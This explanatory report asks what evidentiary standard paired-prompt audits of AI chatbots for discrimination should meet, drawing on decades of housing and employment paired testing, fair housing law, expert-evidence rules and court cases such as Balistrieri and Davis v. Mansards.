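# What Evidentiary Standard Should Paired-Prompt Audits of AI Discrimination Meet?

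## Paired tests, prompt audits and the thresholds evidence must pass

A paired-prompt audit tests a language model for discrimination. An investigator sends the model two prompts that are identical except for a cue to a protected trait, such as race or sex, and compares the outputs. The method is adapted from tests that fair housing groups, government agencies and economists have run on landlords and employers for decades.

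Suppose an apartment complex uses a chatbot to answer leasing inquiries on its website. An investigator asks whether the one-bedroom is still available and can be viewed on Saturday, first as Caleb Peterson and then, in the same words, as Isabella Lopez. Peterson gets a choice of times. Lopez gets a link to the screening criteria and a promise that someone will be in touch. The transcripts show that the answers differed, but not why. The chatbot may have responded to the ethnicity that the surname suggests, or to something else about the name, such as the sex or social class it implies. It might also have given Peterson two different answers if he had written twice.

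Whether the pair is sufficient evidence also depends on who is using it. It would give a fair housing group enough reason to send fifty more pairs, but a judge deciding whether the owner broke the law would need much more evidence. The law firm Spencer Fane reports in *The Next Frontier of Fair Housing Risk* (2026) that advocacy organizations are already testing how automated leasing systems answer questions about vouchers, screening and availability. The firm notes that a chatbot leaves a verbatim record, whereas older tests often relied on someone's memory of a conversation. It also warns that two people with similar questions may get different answers because of their phrasing or follow-up questions.

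### From testers to prompts

In a paired test, two people called testers pose as home seekers or job applicants and approach the same landlord, agent or employer. They are matched on everything relevant except one protected trait. Each tester records how they are treated, and an investigator compares the results. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has sponsored national studies of this kind, and private groups use the same technique to investigate individual landlords. No two people match perfectly, so a pair may also have confounds, which are differences other than the protected trait that could explain the treatment.

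A correspondence study is a paired test on paper or online that uses fictitious applications. The researcher holds the résumé or inquiry constant (the base profile) and changes only the name, which signals the trait. In the best-known example, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that otherwise identical résumés drew more callbacks under White-sounding names than under Black-sounding ones. In a study of rental housing, researchers used a software bot to send inquiries to property managers in the 50 largest US metropolitan areas and examined more than 25,000 interactions, according to *Landlords more likely to respond to renters with white sounding names* (2021), an article in the real-estate news outlet Inman. The names Peterson and Lopez come from that article. Managers were significantly less likely to answer Black and Hispanic renters, and the gap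 varied by city, according to a summary by the research network J-PAL.

A paired-prompt audit tests a language model instead of a landlord or recruiter. In an interview with Stanford's AI institute, *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently*, one of the researchers who adapted the method to language models explained that outsiders cannot inspect a closed model, just as they cannot inspect an employer's mind, so they vary the input and observe the decision. Some audits follow the older designs closely. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) took its names from lists that economists had compiled for résumé studies, built its fictitious careers using a published correspondence-study procedure, and had models evaluate 24,024 Black–White pairs for 6,006 real job postings. In housing, *Racial Steering by Large Language Models* (Liu, So and colleagues, 2024)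 put 168,000 prompts about renting and buying to OpenAI's GPT-4.

Prompts also let investigators do things that human testers cannot. An investigator can state the trait outright, as in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), where the rental prompt describes the applicant as young or old, White or Black, a man or a woman. An investigator can also leave the trait out. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared Black, Hispanic and White home seekers with one whose race the prompt did not mention, and ran every combination of conditions twenty times. Neither the unstated race nor the twenty repetitions would be possible with human testers visiting a real-estate agent. But these audits put researchers' own prompts to general-purpose models, while a landlord or employer uses a deployed system, which includes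 the model and the instructions, data, thresholds and human review around it. An audit of the model alone may or may not predict how that system behaves.

### Two theories of discrimination

The legal theory behind a claim determines what a paired test can prove. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, while disparate impact means a neutral practice that burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. Courts took both theories from employment law and applied them to the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. HUD's *Theories of Discrimination* (1998), a chapter of the department's handbook for investigators, follows the Supreme Court in requiring motive for disparate treatment but not for disparate impact. The motive need not be malicious, so a landlord who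 keeps families off the upper floors out of sincere worry for the children has still discriminated.

Few landlords announce such a motive, so courts usually infer it, in steps. The complainant begins with a prima facie case, a set of basic facts that supports an inference of discrimination unless the other side explains them. In a refusal to rent, there are four:

1. The complainant belongs to a protected group.
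2. The complainant applied for the unit and met the minimum qualifications.
3. The landlord, knowing of the protected status, rejected or passed over the complainant.
4. The unit stayed available to similar people outside the group.

The burden then shifts to the landlord to produce admissible evidence of a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason. This is only a burden of production, so the landlord need not persuade anyone that the reason was the true one. If the landlord meets this burden, the complainant must show that the reason is a pretext. The complainant bears the burden of persuasion throughout and must prove discrimination by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

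Testers can help at two points in this sequence, first by establishing that the unit was still available and then by exposing a pretext. HUD's handbook treats a tester as generally at least as persuasive a comparison as a genuine applicant, provided the tester resembles the complainant in the respect the landlord cites. A White tester with a higher income proves little if the landlord cites the complainant's income, and if the stated reason is a large dog, the investigator needs to look at other people with large dogs. Prompt audits have an advantage because an auditor who learns of the excuse late can add a large dog to both prompts and run the pair again.

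The third element is harder to apply to chatbots. Under the handbook, the landlord need only have suspected the complainant's status, but complainants have lost cases when the only sign of it was how they spoke on the telephone or their home address. A surname typed into a chat window is a similar sign, and perhaps only software read it. The 1998 handbook does not cover that situation.

Under HUD's 2013 rule, as described in the Louisiana Pro Bono Desk Manual's *Proving a Violation* (2023), a complainant alleging disparate impact must first prove that a practice causes or predictably will cause a discriminatory effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest. Even then, the complainant can win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest. The central evidence is statistical. HUD's handbook gives the example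 of an imaginary lender that makes no mortgage loans under $30,000. In the example, 37 of its 135 Black applicants (27.4%) and 53 of its 324 White applicants (16.4%) want smaller loans. An investigator compares the two percentages and judges whether the gap is large enough, but the chapter gives no threshold.

If two matched testers each ask that lender for $25,000, it turns both away, and the paired test finds no difference. A paired test isolates differences in treatment by holding everything else equal, so it misses any burden that falls on a group through the factors held equal.

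Federal agencies have shifted their focus from disparate impact toward intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that disparate-impact claims are available under the Fair Housing Act, though a complainant must trace the disparity to a particular policy. *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*, from the National Apartment Association, reports that HUD decided in September 2025 to prioritize intentional discrimination and that the Justice Department rescinded disparate-impact provisions of its own that December. On January 14, 2026, HUD proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations (Federal Register, 2026), but it had not adopted a final rule when Samad and colleagues wrote in June. Claims would survive the removal, with their interpretation left to the courts, as Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing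 Justice* explains. Fourteen state attorneys general also affirmed in September that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) (2026). Still, a complainant before a federal agency now has more reason to bring evidence of disparate treatment, which paired tests supply.

### Five thresholds

People who argue about whether a prompt audit is "good evidence" often have different decisions in mind. A result may bear on as many as five decisions.

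| Threshold | Who decides | What the result must do |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | A regulator or fair housing group | Raise a suspicion worth investigating |
| Complaint | The complainant, then the agency or court that receives the claim | Supply facts that fit the elements of a claim |
| Admission | The trial judge | Satisfy the rules of evidence |
| Summary judgment | The trial judge | With the other evidence, allow a reasonable jury to find discrimination |
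| Liability | The judge or jury | With the other evidence, make discrimination more likely than not |

Much of the work falls in the first two rows of the table. Private fair housing organizations and the Justice Department processed 20,805 housing complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before, according to NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026). NFHA does not read the drop as a decline in discrimination, because cuts forced most of the private groups to reduce services and HUD withheld its own figures. Groups this stretched can use an inexpensive test to decide where to look, even if the results would never persuade a jury. Testing can also produce plaintiffs. Spencer Fane points out that testers may themselves have standing to sue (a legally recognized injury of their own), and that almost anyone can now test a chatbot remotely and anonymously.

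Courts distinguish between the admissibility, weight and sufficiency of evidence. Admissibility is whether a judge or jury may hear the evidence, weight is how much it counts once they have heard it, and sufficiency is whether it is enough to support a finding. The chatbot pair is probably admissible, because the investigator can testify to what the chatbot wrote, and it carries some weight. But with no sign of how often the chatbot contradicts itself, the pair may well be insufficient on its own. A large audit can have the opposite problem. It might be sufficient if a jury believed it, but no jury will hear it if the judge excludes the expert who explains it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the 1993 Supreme Court case on scientific testimony, the trial judge had excluded the plaintiffs' causation expert and then granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial.

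Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs that exclusion and applies only to expert opinion. A lay witness may report perceptions and draw everyday inferences from them. In an example from the committee notes printed with *Rule 702* in the U.S. Code (2023), a lay witness could say that a stain looked like blood but would have to qualify as an expert to say that bruising around the eyes indicates skull trauma. By the same logic, a tester can recount two conversations, but a statistician who attributes a gap across 5,000 pairs to race is giving an expert opinion. Courts do not always admit such opinions. In the Gundaker rulings, a court barred experts from interpreting housing tests.

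Under the rule, whoever offers the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. *Daubert* suggested factors for judging reliability: whether the method can be or has been tested, peer review, the known or potential error rate, the existence of standards and controls, and general acceptance in the field. In a discrimination case, the judge therefore applies "more likely than not" to the method's reliability, and the judge or jury later applies it to the discrimination itself. The committee notes quote an appeals court as saying that reliability is a lower standard than correctness.

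It is still a real bar. *Daubert* also mentioned cross-examination as the way to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence, and the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) says that some readers wrongly took this as permission to admit shaky opinions and let juries sort them out. A 2023 amendment aimed to stop the practice. Many courts had treated doubts about an expert's factual basis or application of a method as questions of weight. Carlton Fields's *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* reports that the committee called such rulings "an incorrect application" of the rule. A judge may therefore exclude an audit with a poor sample of prompts before a jury sees it.

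### Where the disagreement lies

Four views compete over what a prompt audit should have to show:

- Its results are facts, much like a tester's account of a visit, and a judge or jury should weigh them.
- It must first meet the standards of research, with controls, adequate samples and known error rates.
- It counts only if it tests the deployed system that made or shaped the decision.
- Real selection outcomes, meaning who actually got the apartment, loan or interview, should carry the proof.

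These views differ on three questions. The first is whether a cue such as swapping Peterson for Lopez changes ethnicity alone or several things at once. The second is how to count differences, since the same answers can show a large gap or none depending on the measure and the allowance for chance. The third is whether results hold across prompts and settings, and there is reason for concern that they don't. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage, with applications that differed only by name. None of the replication's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction, and asking the models to rank applicants instead of rating them produced effects comparable to those of the names.

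## How housing and employment programs design and run paired tests

Housing researchers have long had to separate the effect of race from other differences between paired testers. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, date the first paired tests to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups ran them together. HUD later sponsored national studies in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The Urban Institute, a research organization, ran the last three, and its reports on the 2000 study are detailed enough for a reader to follow a single test from start to finish.

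### A housing test, step by step

Each test in the 2000 study described in *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* (Turner, Ross and colleagues, 2002) began with a newspaper advertisement. Every week, couriers delivered the Sunday papers from the test cities to the Urban Institute, where staff drew a random sample of the real-estate ads, excluding luxury homes, subsidized housing and homes for sale by owner. Real homeseekers choose whom to approach, and those who expect bad treatment may avoid certain agents. Records of completed sales and rentals would not show the treatment they avoided. Random sampling addresses this problem because the researchers choose the agent, and in a paired test they send both testers to the same one.

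A coordinator at a local fair housing group then called before every rental test to confirm that the apartment was still available and to find out its rent, size and move-in date. Without this call, many pairs would have asked about apartments that were already rented.

The two testers, already similar in age, sex and dress, then received closely matched profiles that covered income, assets, debts, credit standing, job history, family and reason for moving, all suited to the advertised home. This rules out the most obvious innocent explanation, that the agent preferred the better-qualified customer. In the national studies, the minority tester always had a slightly higher income, so any leftover effect of income should have favored that tester.

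Researchers can't assign race at random, so even matched White and Black testers may differ in education, confidence or manner. The researchers tried to control these differences by training testers to ask scripted questions, end the visit in a set way, and express no preference for any neighborhood. The 2000 study also recorded some testers' real incomes and education. Oh and Yinger report that adjusting for them made little difference, though other traits could still bias the results.

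Testers' expectations are another confound. Some studies keep testers "blind" by telling them only that they are helping with research on how agents market housing. The 1989 and 2000 studies did not, partly because trainees could look around the room and guess the purpose. Telling testers the purpose also let the trainers in 2000 prepare them for bad treatment, in case a strong reaction spoiled the test. Many testers had come back upset in 1989, when one agent drove off after seeing a Black tester get out of a car.

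The researchers randomized which tester went first and kept the visits close together, though not so close that the agent would become suspicious. Order matters because someone else may rent the apartment between visits, and the second tester would then be told it is gone. In the 1977 study, which did not randomize the order, Black testers always went first in rental tests and White testers always went first in sales tests. If homes went off the market between visits, this fixed order would have hidden some discrimination in rentals and exaggerated it in sales.

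At the visit, each tester asked about the advertised home, then about similar ones, and tried to inspect at least three. In 1977, testers had asked only for a type of housing. Turner, Edwards and Mikelsons (1991) explain in *Housing Discrimination Study* that starting each visit from a particular ad ensured that both testers opened with the same request. The testers did not submit applications, agree to credit checks or make offers.

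Afterward the testers filled out standard forms separately and did not compare notes, so neither could influence the other's account. They also did not record any opinion about whether they had met discrimination. In about 10% of tests, the coordinator also required a full written narrative. Testers did not know in advance which visits these would be, which discouraged careless or made-up reports. The coordinator went over the forms with each tester in person and kept the file open for 14 days to log any calls or letters from the agent.

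*Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (National Research Council, 2002) reports that only the central research team compared the two testers' accounts, so the coordinator who managed the testers did not judge whether the agent had discriminated. In *Prove It!* (2019), Freiberg recalls coordinating tests in Milwaukee for the 1977 study and then, against instructions, analyzing them locally. He and his colleagues found some kind of differential treatment in roughly 45% of rental tests and 63% of sales tests.

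### Gross and net measures

For any one outcome, such as whether the agent offered to show the apartment, the agent can favor the White tester, favor the minority tester, or treat both alike. The gross measure is the share of all pairs in which the agent favored the White tester. The net measure is the gross measure minus the share in which the agent favored the minority tester. In the 2012 rental tests, for example, agents favored the White tester over the Black tester in 28.4% of pairs and the Black tester in 19.6%, so the gross measure was 28.4% and the net measure was 8.8%.

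The two measures differ in how they handle chance. Suppose that agents favor White testers because of race in a share *D* of pairs and favor minority testers because of race in a share *d*. Chance events, such as an agent forgetting about a vacancy, favor the White tester in a share *R* of pairs and the minority tester in a share *r*. Then:

- Gross measure = *D* + *R*
- Net measure = (*D* + *R*) − (*d* + *r*)

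The gross measure is too high by *R*. If random differences favor both groups equally often, *R* and *r* cancel and the net measure equals *D* − *d*, which is too low if agents sometimes favor minority testers because of race. Ross (2002), in *Paired Testing and the 2000 Housing Discrimination Survey*, gives the example of an agent who won't show a White customer a home in a minority neighborhood. The net measure subtracts that case, even though it is also discrimination.

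Turner and colleagues therefore treat the gross figure as an upper bound on discrimination and the net figure as a lower bound, though chance can occasionally lower the gross figure as well as raise it. Researchers at a National Research Council workshop agreed that the gross measure would be the right one if testers matched perfectly and met identical circumstances. Most of the argument over which figure to report is about how far a test falls short of those conditions.

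Researchers must also choose how to combine outcomes. The 2000 study tracked fourteen outcomes for each visit and summarized them in two ways. Under the "consistency" rule, a test favored the White tester only if that tester did better on at least one outcome and the minority tester did better on none. Under the "hierarchical" rule, the researchers ranked the outcomes by importance before seeing any results, and the highest-ranked outcome on which the testers differed decided the test. Turner, Ross and colleagues (2003) applied both rules to rental tests in Alabama, California, Georgia and New York in the supplement to *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets*. White testers came out ahead of Black testers in 22.3% of tests under the consistency rule and 52.3% under the hierarchical rule. The net figures were 5.1% and 13.3%. Because both sets of figures came from the same visits, readers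 need to know which rule produced a headline rate and whether the researchers chose that rule in advance.

### What the four national studies found

All four studies measured whether the agent told each tester that a rental was available. The table shows this outcome for pairs of Black and White testers, with figures from Oh and Yinger.

| Study | Groups compared with White testers | Pairs | Metro areas | Gross | Net |
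|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Black | 3,264 | 40 | 30% | 19% |
| 1989 | Black, Hispanic | 3,800 | 25 | 19% | 7% |
| 2000 | Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American | 4,600 | 23 | 12% | 4% |
| 2012 | Black, Hispanic, Asian | 8,047 | 28 | 5% | 0% |

On this measure, the bluntest form of discrimination against Black renters had almost disappeared by 2012, but other forms persisted. White homebuyers inspected more homes than Black homebuyers in 38% of tests in 1977 and 37% in 2012, and the net figure fell only from 10% to 9%. In 2012, agents also told White homebuyers about more available homes in a net 13.4% of tests. HUD titled its release announcing the results *Racial and Ethnic Minorities Face More Subtle Housing Discrimination* (2013).

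Between 1989 and 2000, the share of tests that consistently favored the White tester fell from 29.0% to 17.0% for Black homebuyers and from 26.4% to 21.6% for Black renters. It did not change significantly for Hispanic renters, and was 25.7% in 2000. Steering, in which agents direct customers of different races to different neighborhoods, became more common for Black homebuyers over the same period.

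These comparisons over time are approximate. Besides the changes to visit order and opening requests, the 2012 study let testers make appointments by email. Figures for a single year can also differ between sources. For the outcome in the table, Ross gives 1989 gross and net rates of 17.2% and 5.5%, whereas the table has 19% and 7%. The table's figures come from the 2000 study, whose researchers redefined some measures and adjusted the weights to make 1989 and 2000 comparable. A gap of a point or two between studies is therefore weak evidence of change.

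Critics have argued that the studies understate discrimination. The Huffington Post's *New Report Demonstrates Persistence of Housing Discrimination But Understates the True Extent*, a commentary on the 2012 results, cites the Urban Institute's conservative methods. This criticism has merit because the tests stop before anyone applies for a lease or a mortgage, so they miss any discrimination that happens later. At the National Research Council workshop, one participant warned that measured discrimination could fall because it had moved to a later stage of the transaction. Staff from HUD and the Urban Institute accepted that this was possible and doubted that paired testing could solve the problem, since testers do not submit applications.

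The sample of homes is another weakness. In 1989, most of the homes that agents advertised or recommended were in predominantly White, middle-income neighborhoods. Turner and colleagues found that minority neighborhoods were underrepresented in the ads even after they accounted for the number and value of owner-occupied homes there. This skew may also explain why the steering they measured was mild. The neighborhoods that agents offered to Black and White testers differed in White share by an average of only three percentage points.

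But the studies may also overstate the problem. The gross figures include differences in treatment that arose by chance. Testers also go wherever the researchers send them, while a real Black homeseeker may know which agents to avoid and so meet discrimination less often, though avoiding them may mean a longer search or a worse home. The 2012 result is good evidence that agents rarely hid advertised apartments from well-qualified Black renters at first contact, but weak evidence about who got the lease.

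### Three-person tests

The net measure assumes that chance favors minority testers as often as it favors White testers, and that nothing else favors minority testers. Researchers can check this by adding a third tester. If two White testers with the same profile get different answers from the same agent, race cannot be the reason. A same-race pair is thus a placebo pair that shows how much treatment varies by chance.

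The Urban Institute tried this in Baltimore and Miami in 2001, with about 70 tests of each market in each city. Fair housing groups that use three testers in investigations usually send a White tester, then a minority tester, then a second White tester. This "sandwich" is powerful evidence if only the middle tester is turned down. It is less suited to research because the two White visits are the furthest apart, so more can change between them. The Urban Institute instead sent the two same-race testers one right after the other.

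One result from Miami shows how the arithmetic works. The question was whether the agent told a homebuyer that he or she was qualified to buy. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

- In 24 of 70 pairs, the agent said it only to the non-Hispanic White tester, so the gross measure is 24/70, or 34.3%.
- In 4 of 70 pairs, the agent said it only to the Hispanic tester, so the net measure is (24 − 4)/70, or 28.6%.
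- In 21 of the 65 tests with a third visit, one same-race tester did better than the other, a rate of 32.3%. (This rate counts differences in one direction only, such as when the second Hispanic tester did better than the first.)

If 32.3% is the right allowance for chance, the estimate of discrimination falls from 28.6% to 2.0% (34.3% − 32.3%). So the net measure, which is supposed to be a lower bound, may be far too high.

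The direction of the differences still suggests that ethnicity mattered. Chance alone should favor both groups about equally, and would split the 28 discordant pairs as unevenly as 24 to 4 less than once in 5,000 tries. Same-race testers also differed surprisingly often. An annex to HUD's *Discrimination in Metropolitan Housing Markets* offers a possible explanation for similar results in the preliminary data. Agents who worry about fair housing enforcement may take extra care to be consistent when customers of different races visit in quick succession, and less care when the customers are of the same race. If so, even a placebo pair is an imperfect measure of chance.

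Sometimes the correction went the other way. In Baltimore, agents invited only the Black renter to fill out an application in 30.0% of pairs and only the White renter in 10.0%, for a net measure of −20.0%. Same-race testers differed in just 8.7% of tests, so chance does not explain why Black testers received more invitations. (The study counts an invitation as encouragement, but some applicants might see the form as a hurdle.)

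The two ways of allowing for chance gave significantly different answers in six of the 80 comparisons. At the researchers' minimum confidence level of 90%, chance alone would produce about eight. Turner and colleagues concluded that most, if not all, minority-favored treatment was random and that the ordinary net measure was reasonable. They also called the results preliminary, and with only about 70 tests per group, they had little power to detect a difference. The experiment supports the net measure more strongly as an average over many outcomes than as a figure for any single outcome.

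### How enforcement tests differ

The Urban Institute's researchers repeatedly say in their reports that they did not design their tests to prove that a particular agent broke the law. Enforcement tests do have that purpose, and investigators run them quite differently. According to HUD's *Fair Housing Enforcement Organizations Use Testing To Expose Discrimination* (2014), private fair housing groups do most enforcement testing, though the Justice Department and some state and local agencies also run tests.

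An enforcement test usually starts with a complaint. In 2009 a Black couple, Marcus and Brenda Young, asked about a two-bedroom apartment at Geneva Terrace in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Staff repeatedly told them that nothing was available, despite signs and advertisements for vacancies. Staff then told a White friend who phoned that there were vacancies, but told Brenda Young, who called 15 minutes later, that there were none. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Fair Housing Council then sent two pairs of testers, and both times the White tester learned of vacancies and the Black tester did not. HUD and the state issued charges. The case settled three years after the first incident, with $47,500 for the Youngs and fair housing training for the owners.

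The two pairs at Geneva Terrace were persuasive because they repeated what had already happened to the Youngs, at the same building and on the same question. Two pairs would be too few to estimate discrimination in La Crosse.

Enforcement investigators also change the test as they go. In another Milwaukee case, a landlord kept missing appointments with a Black family, which left nothing to compare. The council sent a White tester to view the apartment and had a Black tester intercept the landlord on the way out. The landlord claimed that the White tester had reserved the apartment, but that tester had turned it down. A second White tester then confirmed that it was still available. A research protocol would not allow such changes, since every agent has to face the same test.

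Other differences follow from the same purpose. The minority tester usually gets slightly better qualifications, which makes it harder for the landlord to cite income as the reason for treating that tester worse. Investigators record conversations where the law permits, while HUD's national studies rely on written reports. Investigators also often retest after they see a disparity, to show that it was not an isolated incident. Retesting strengthens the case against a landlord, but it makes the results unsuitable for estimating how common discrimination is, because landlords under suspicion are tested the most.

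The two kinds of testing can also interfere with each other. The same local fair housing groups often do both, and at the National Research Council workshop the statistician Stephen Fienberg worried that agents who knew about enforcement testing might behave differently or warn one another. The researchers replied that they would probably hear quickly if agents became aware of the tests.

Newsday's investigation of real-estate agents on Long Island falls somewhere in between. Between April 2016 and August 2017, the newspaper sent 25 testers with hidden cameras to meet agents from 12 large brokerage brands. The Fair Housing Justice Center, a New York testing group, trained the testers. They completed 109 tests, but according to Newsday's *How we did it*, reporters set aside 23, mostly because a tester had strayed from the script. In one discarded pair, a White tester had asked for homes within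 30 minutes of Bethpage and an Asian tester for homes within 20. Even that small difference might well have changed which towns the agent suggested.

Newsday found no sign of unequal treatment in 30 of the 86 remaining pairs. It sent the other 56 to two fair housing specialists, the law professor Robert Schwemm and Fred Freiberg, the former Milwaukee coordinator, who had once led a national testing program at the Justice Department. Neither knew the other's findings, and Newsday counted a test only if both saw evidence of disparate treatment. Both did in 34 cases, or 40% of the 86. PBS's *Newsday Investigates Long Island Divided* reports the same total. The rate was 49% for Black testers, 39% for Hispanic testers and 19% for Asian testers, according to The Daily Beast's *Long Island Realtors Consistently Discriminate Against Minorities*.

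Requiring two independent opinions is a good safeguard against overreading a transcript, though Freiberg had also helped to train the testers. The design does less to rule out chance differences. The median gap between paired visits was 57 days, long enough for an agent's listings to change completely. Newsday checked Zillow data and found similar numbers of homes on the market on the relevant dates, an average of 304 for White testers and 296 for the others. But it tested each agent only once and used no placebo pairs. It also did not subtract cases in which a minority tester did better, so its 40% figure is closer to a gross measure than a net one.

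Newsday acknowledged that a single test per agent does not prove legal wrongdoing. Enforcement agencies generally want several tests before they file charges, but they do bring cases based on one if the agent has openly expressed bias. Even so, New York's Department of State later penalized 15 of the 36 agents Newsday had named.

### From job interviews to résumés

Researchers also used paired tests to study employers. Around 1990 the Urban Institute sent matched pairs of testers to apply for jobs in person. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman reanalyzed the results in 1993 and argued that traits the researchers had not matched could bias a paired test in either direction.

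Unintended differences between testers are a bigger worry in employment tests than in housing tests. Housing agents ask customers about relatively few traits, so a short list of assigned facts makes two testers nearly identical for the agent's purposes. An employer interviewing an applicant judges the whole person, including much that no script can standardize. Consistent with this, Ross describes the findings on whether such differences affected testers' treatment as mixed for employment tests, while the housing data did not support the idea.

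Correspondence studies avoid the problem by sending written applications instead of testers. Researchers can assign names to applications at random, so across many applications the White and Black names appear on equally good résumés, and no applicant's manner or appearance can affect the result. However, researchers see only the employer's first response, such as the callbacks that Bertrand and Mullainathan counted, and not who would get the job.

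Random assignment also lets a correspondence study work without pairs. A researcher can send each employer or landlord a single application and compare the average response to White and Black names. Oh and Yinger note that this lowers the risk of detection, since no one receives two similar inquiries in a short time. Unpaired studies are less precise, however. Suppose that out of 100 employers, 30 call back everyone, 60 call back no one, and 10 call back only White applicants. A paired study finds ten employers who treated the pair differently, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. An unpaired study sends White names to half of the employers and Black names to the other half. On average, it gets 20 callbacks out of 50 for White names and 15 out of 50 for Black names, a difference that chance could easily produce.

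Unpaired studies make up for this with larger samples, which are cheap to collect by email, but they cannot produce a gross measure because no employer considers both applicants. Auditors who test AI models can usually avoid this trade-off by sending each prompt in a fresh session. They can then keep the pairs, because the model has no access to the other prompt when it responds.

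## The view that test results are facts for a judge or jury to weigh

On the simplest view, a prompt audit needs no special standard. An investigator who typed two messages and saved the replies can testify to what she sent and what came back. The company can offer its explanation, and the judge or jury can decide whether to believe it. The precedent is housing cases, where courts have long heard testers as they would any other eyewitness.

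### The Justice Department's argument

The Justice Department's *Brief of the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed in the Gundaker litigation, is the fullest statement of this view. A St. Louis fair housing group had sued the real-estate company Gordon A. Gundaker for racial steering, relying on its own tests. The company asked the court to exclude the tests and the experts who had analyzed them. In March 2000 the judge set a hearing on the *Daubert* challenge and noted that there was "little or no law" on how *Daubert* applied to housing-test methodology. The department, which had by then filed 60 cases based on its own testing program, argued that *Daubert* did not apply to the tests.

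Its argument starts with why judges screen experts. An expert may give opinions about events he or she never saw, so the judge first checks that the opinions have a reliable basis. A tester gives no opinion and describes only what happened in the room. The department compared testers to undercover officers, who also pose as customers and later testify about the conversation without judges asking them for a known error rate.

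The department also argued that jurors can interpret a test without an expert. Jurors can judge the usual innocent explanations for different treatment, which are that someone rented the apartment between the two visits or that the testers asked for different things. In *Elloitt et al v. QF Circa 37, LLC et al*, a disability case, a federal court similarly found that a lay jury could decide without expert help whether the defendants had treated the plaintiffs differently.

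On this view, flaws in a test affect its weight. Gundaker complained that the group had not used an established method, and the department replied that the company could raise this on cross-examination. A judge could still exclude a test under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence. But the department thought only "an extreme case" would qualify.

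The department's argument was narrow. It took no position on the group's experts, whom the judge later barred from interpreting the tests, and it accepted that a social scientist who uses test data to estimate a rate of discrimination is giving an opinion. Almost all of its precedents came before *Daubert*. The department answered that defendants could have challenged expert evidence under the older "general acceptance" standard, and that it had found no reported case of anyone using that standard against housing tests. This shows that courts were used to hearing testers, but it is weaker evidence that they had considered the objection and rejected it.

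### What judges and juries have inferred

In *United States v. Balistrieri* (1992), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a jury's verdict against the owner and the rental agent of the Shorecrest Apartments in Milwaukee. The evidence included five paired tests over about six weeks in 1989. The first was a training exercise for a new tester, but its results looked suspicious, so the local fair housing council ordered more.

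| Test | What the agent told or showed the Black tester | What the agent told or showed the White tester |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apartment 321 at $500 | The same apartment at $480, plus the laundry and storage rooms |
| 2 | Perhaps a two-bedroom after June, at $850 | A two-bedroom from June 1, at $700 |
| 3 | One one-bedroom, at $525; no application | Two one-bedrooms, one of them at $475, and word of two more |
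| 4 | Apartment 615 at $525, available in July | The same apartment at $500, available in early June, and two others |
| 5 | A one-bedroom at $525, with no date | Apartment 204 at $475, available June 15 |

The two testers visited within a day of each other, and in three of the tests within about two hours. Two real apartment seekers also testified. The agent had told a Black woman that a lake-view apartment was gone, and had let a White woman take one without the usual application and credit check.

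The government had to prove a pattern or practice, meaning that discrimination was the defendants' regular way of doing business. The Seventh Circuit held that the jury could infer one because the agent had treated Black apartment seekers worse at all six opportunities in little more than a month. It distinguished an earlier case in which evidence of age discrimination against eleven employees over two years at a large factory had not been enough. The court set no minimum number of tests and did no statistics. If a coin flip had decided which tester did better, the chance of all five tests going against the Black tester would have been 1 in 32. Without the first test, which prompted the others, the chance would have been 1 in 16. The jury also had other evidence, including the quoted rents, the dates and the two real applicants.

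The testers in *Davis v. Mansards* (1984) were much less closely matched. Wesley and Bessie Davis, a Black couple, applied for a two-bedroom apartment in a complex of 1,337 units in Griffith, Indiana. The manager approved their application but told them nothing was available, and eleven months later he returned their deposit. A local open housing center then sent a White tester and a Black tester several days apart, but decided the results were "not sufficient", partly because neither tester had filled out a written report.

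Its next test, on April 13, 1982, was better. At 5:02 p.m., Cecil and Glindolyn Johnson, who are Black, asked for a two-bedroom apartment or whatever was available. The agent said nothing was available and suggested they think it over before leaving a deposit. At 5:30, a White couple, the Shirases, arrived, and the same agent offered them their choice of two-bedroom apartments, of which about 77 were vacant. The judge, who heard the case without a jury, also considered a third pair of visits from October 1982. He or she also compared a White tester's visit in 1981 with that of a Black doctor who had applied four days earlier.

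The defendants pointed to many differences within these pairs. For example, Cecil Johnson wanted to move "about June", while his wife would have moved at any time. The judge tested such excuses against the treatment of the White visitors. The Shirases had also been unsure about their move, and the agent had let them choose their own date. The differences might have affected who finally got an apartment, but they did not explain why the agent discouraged the Johnsons from applying. The judge found for the Davises and the Johnsons.

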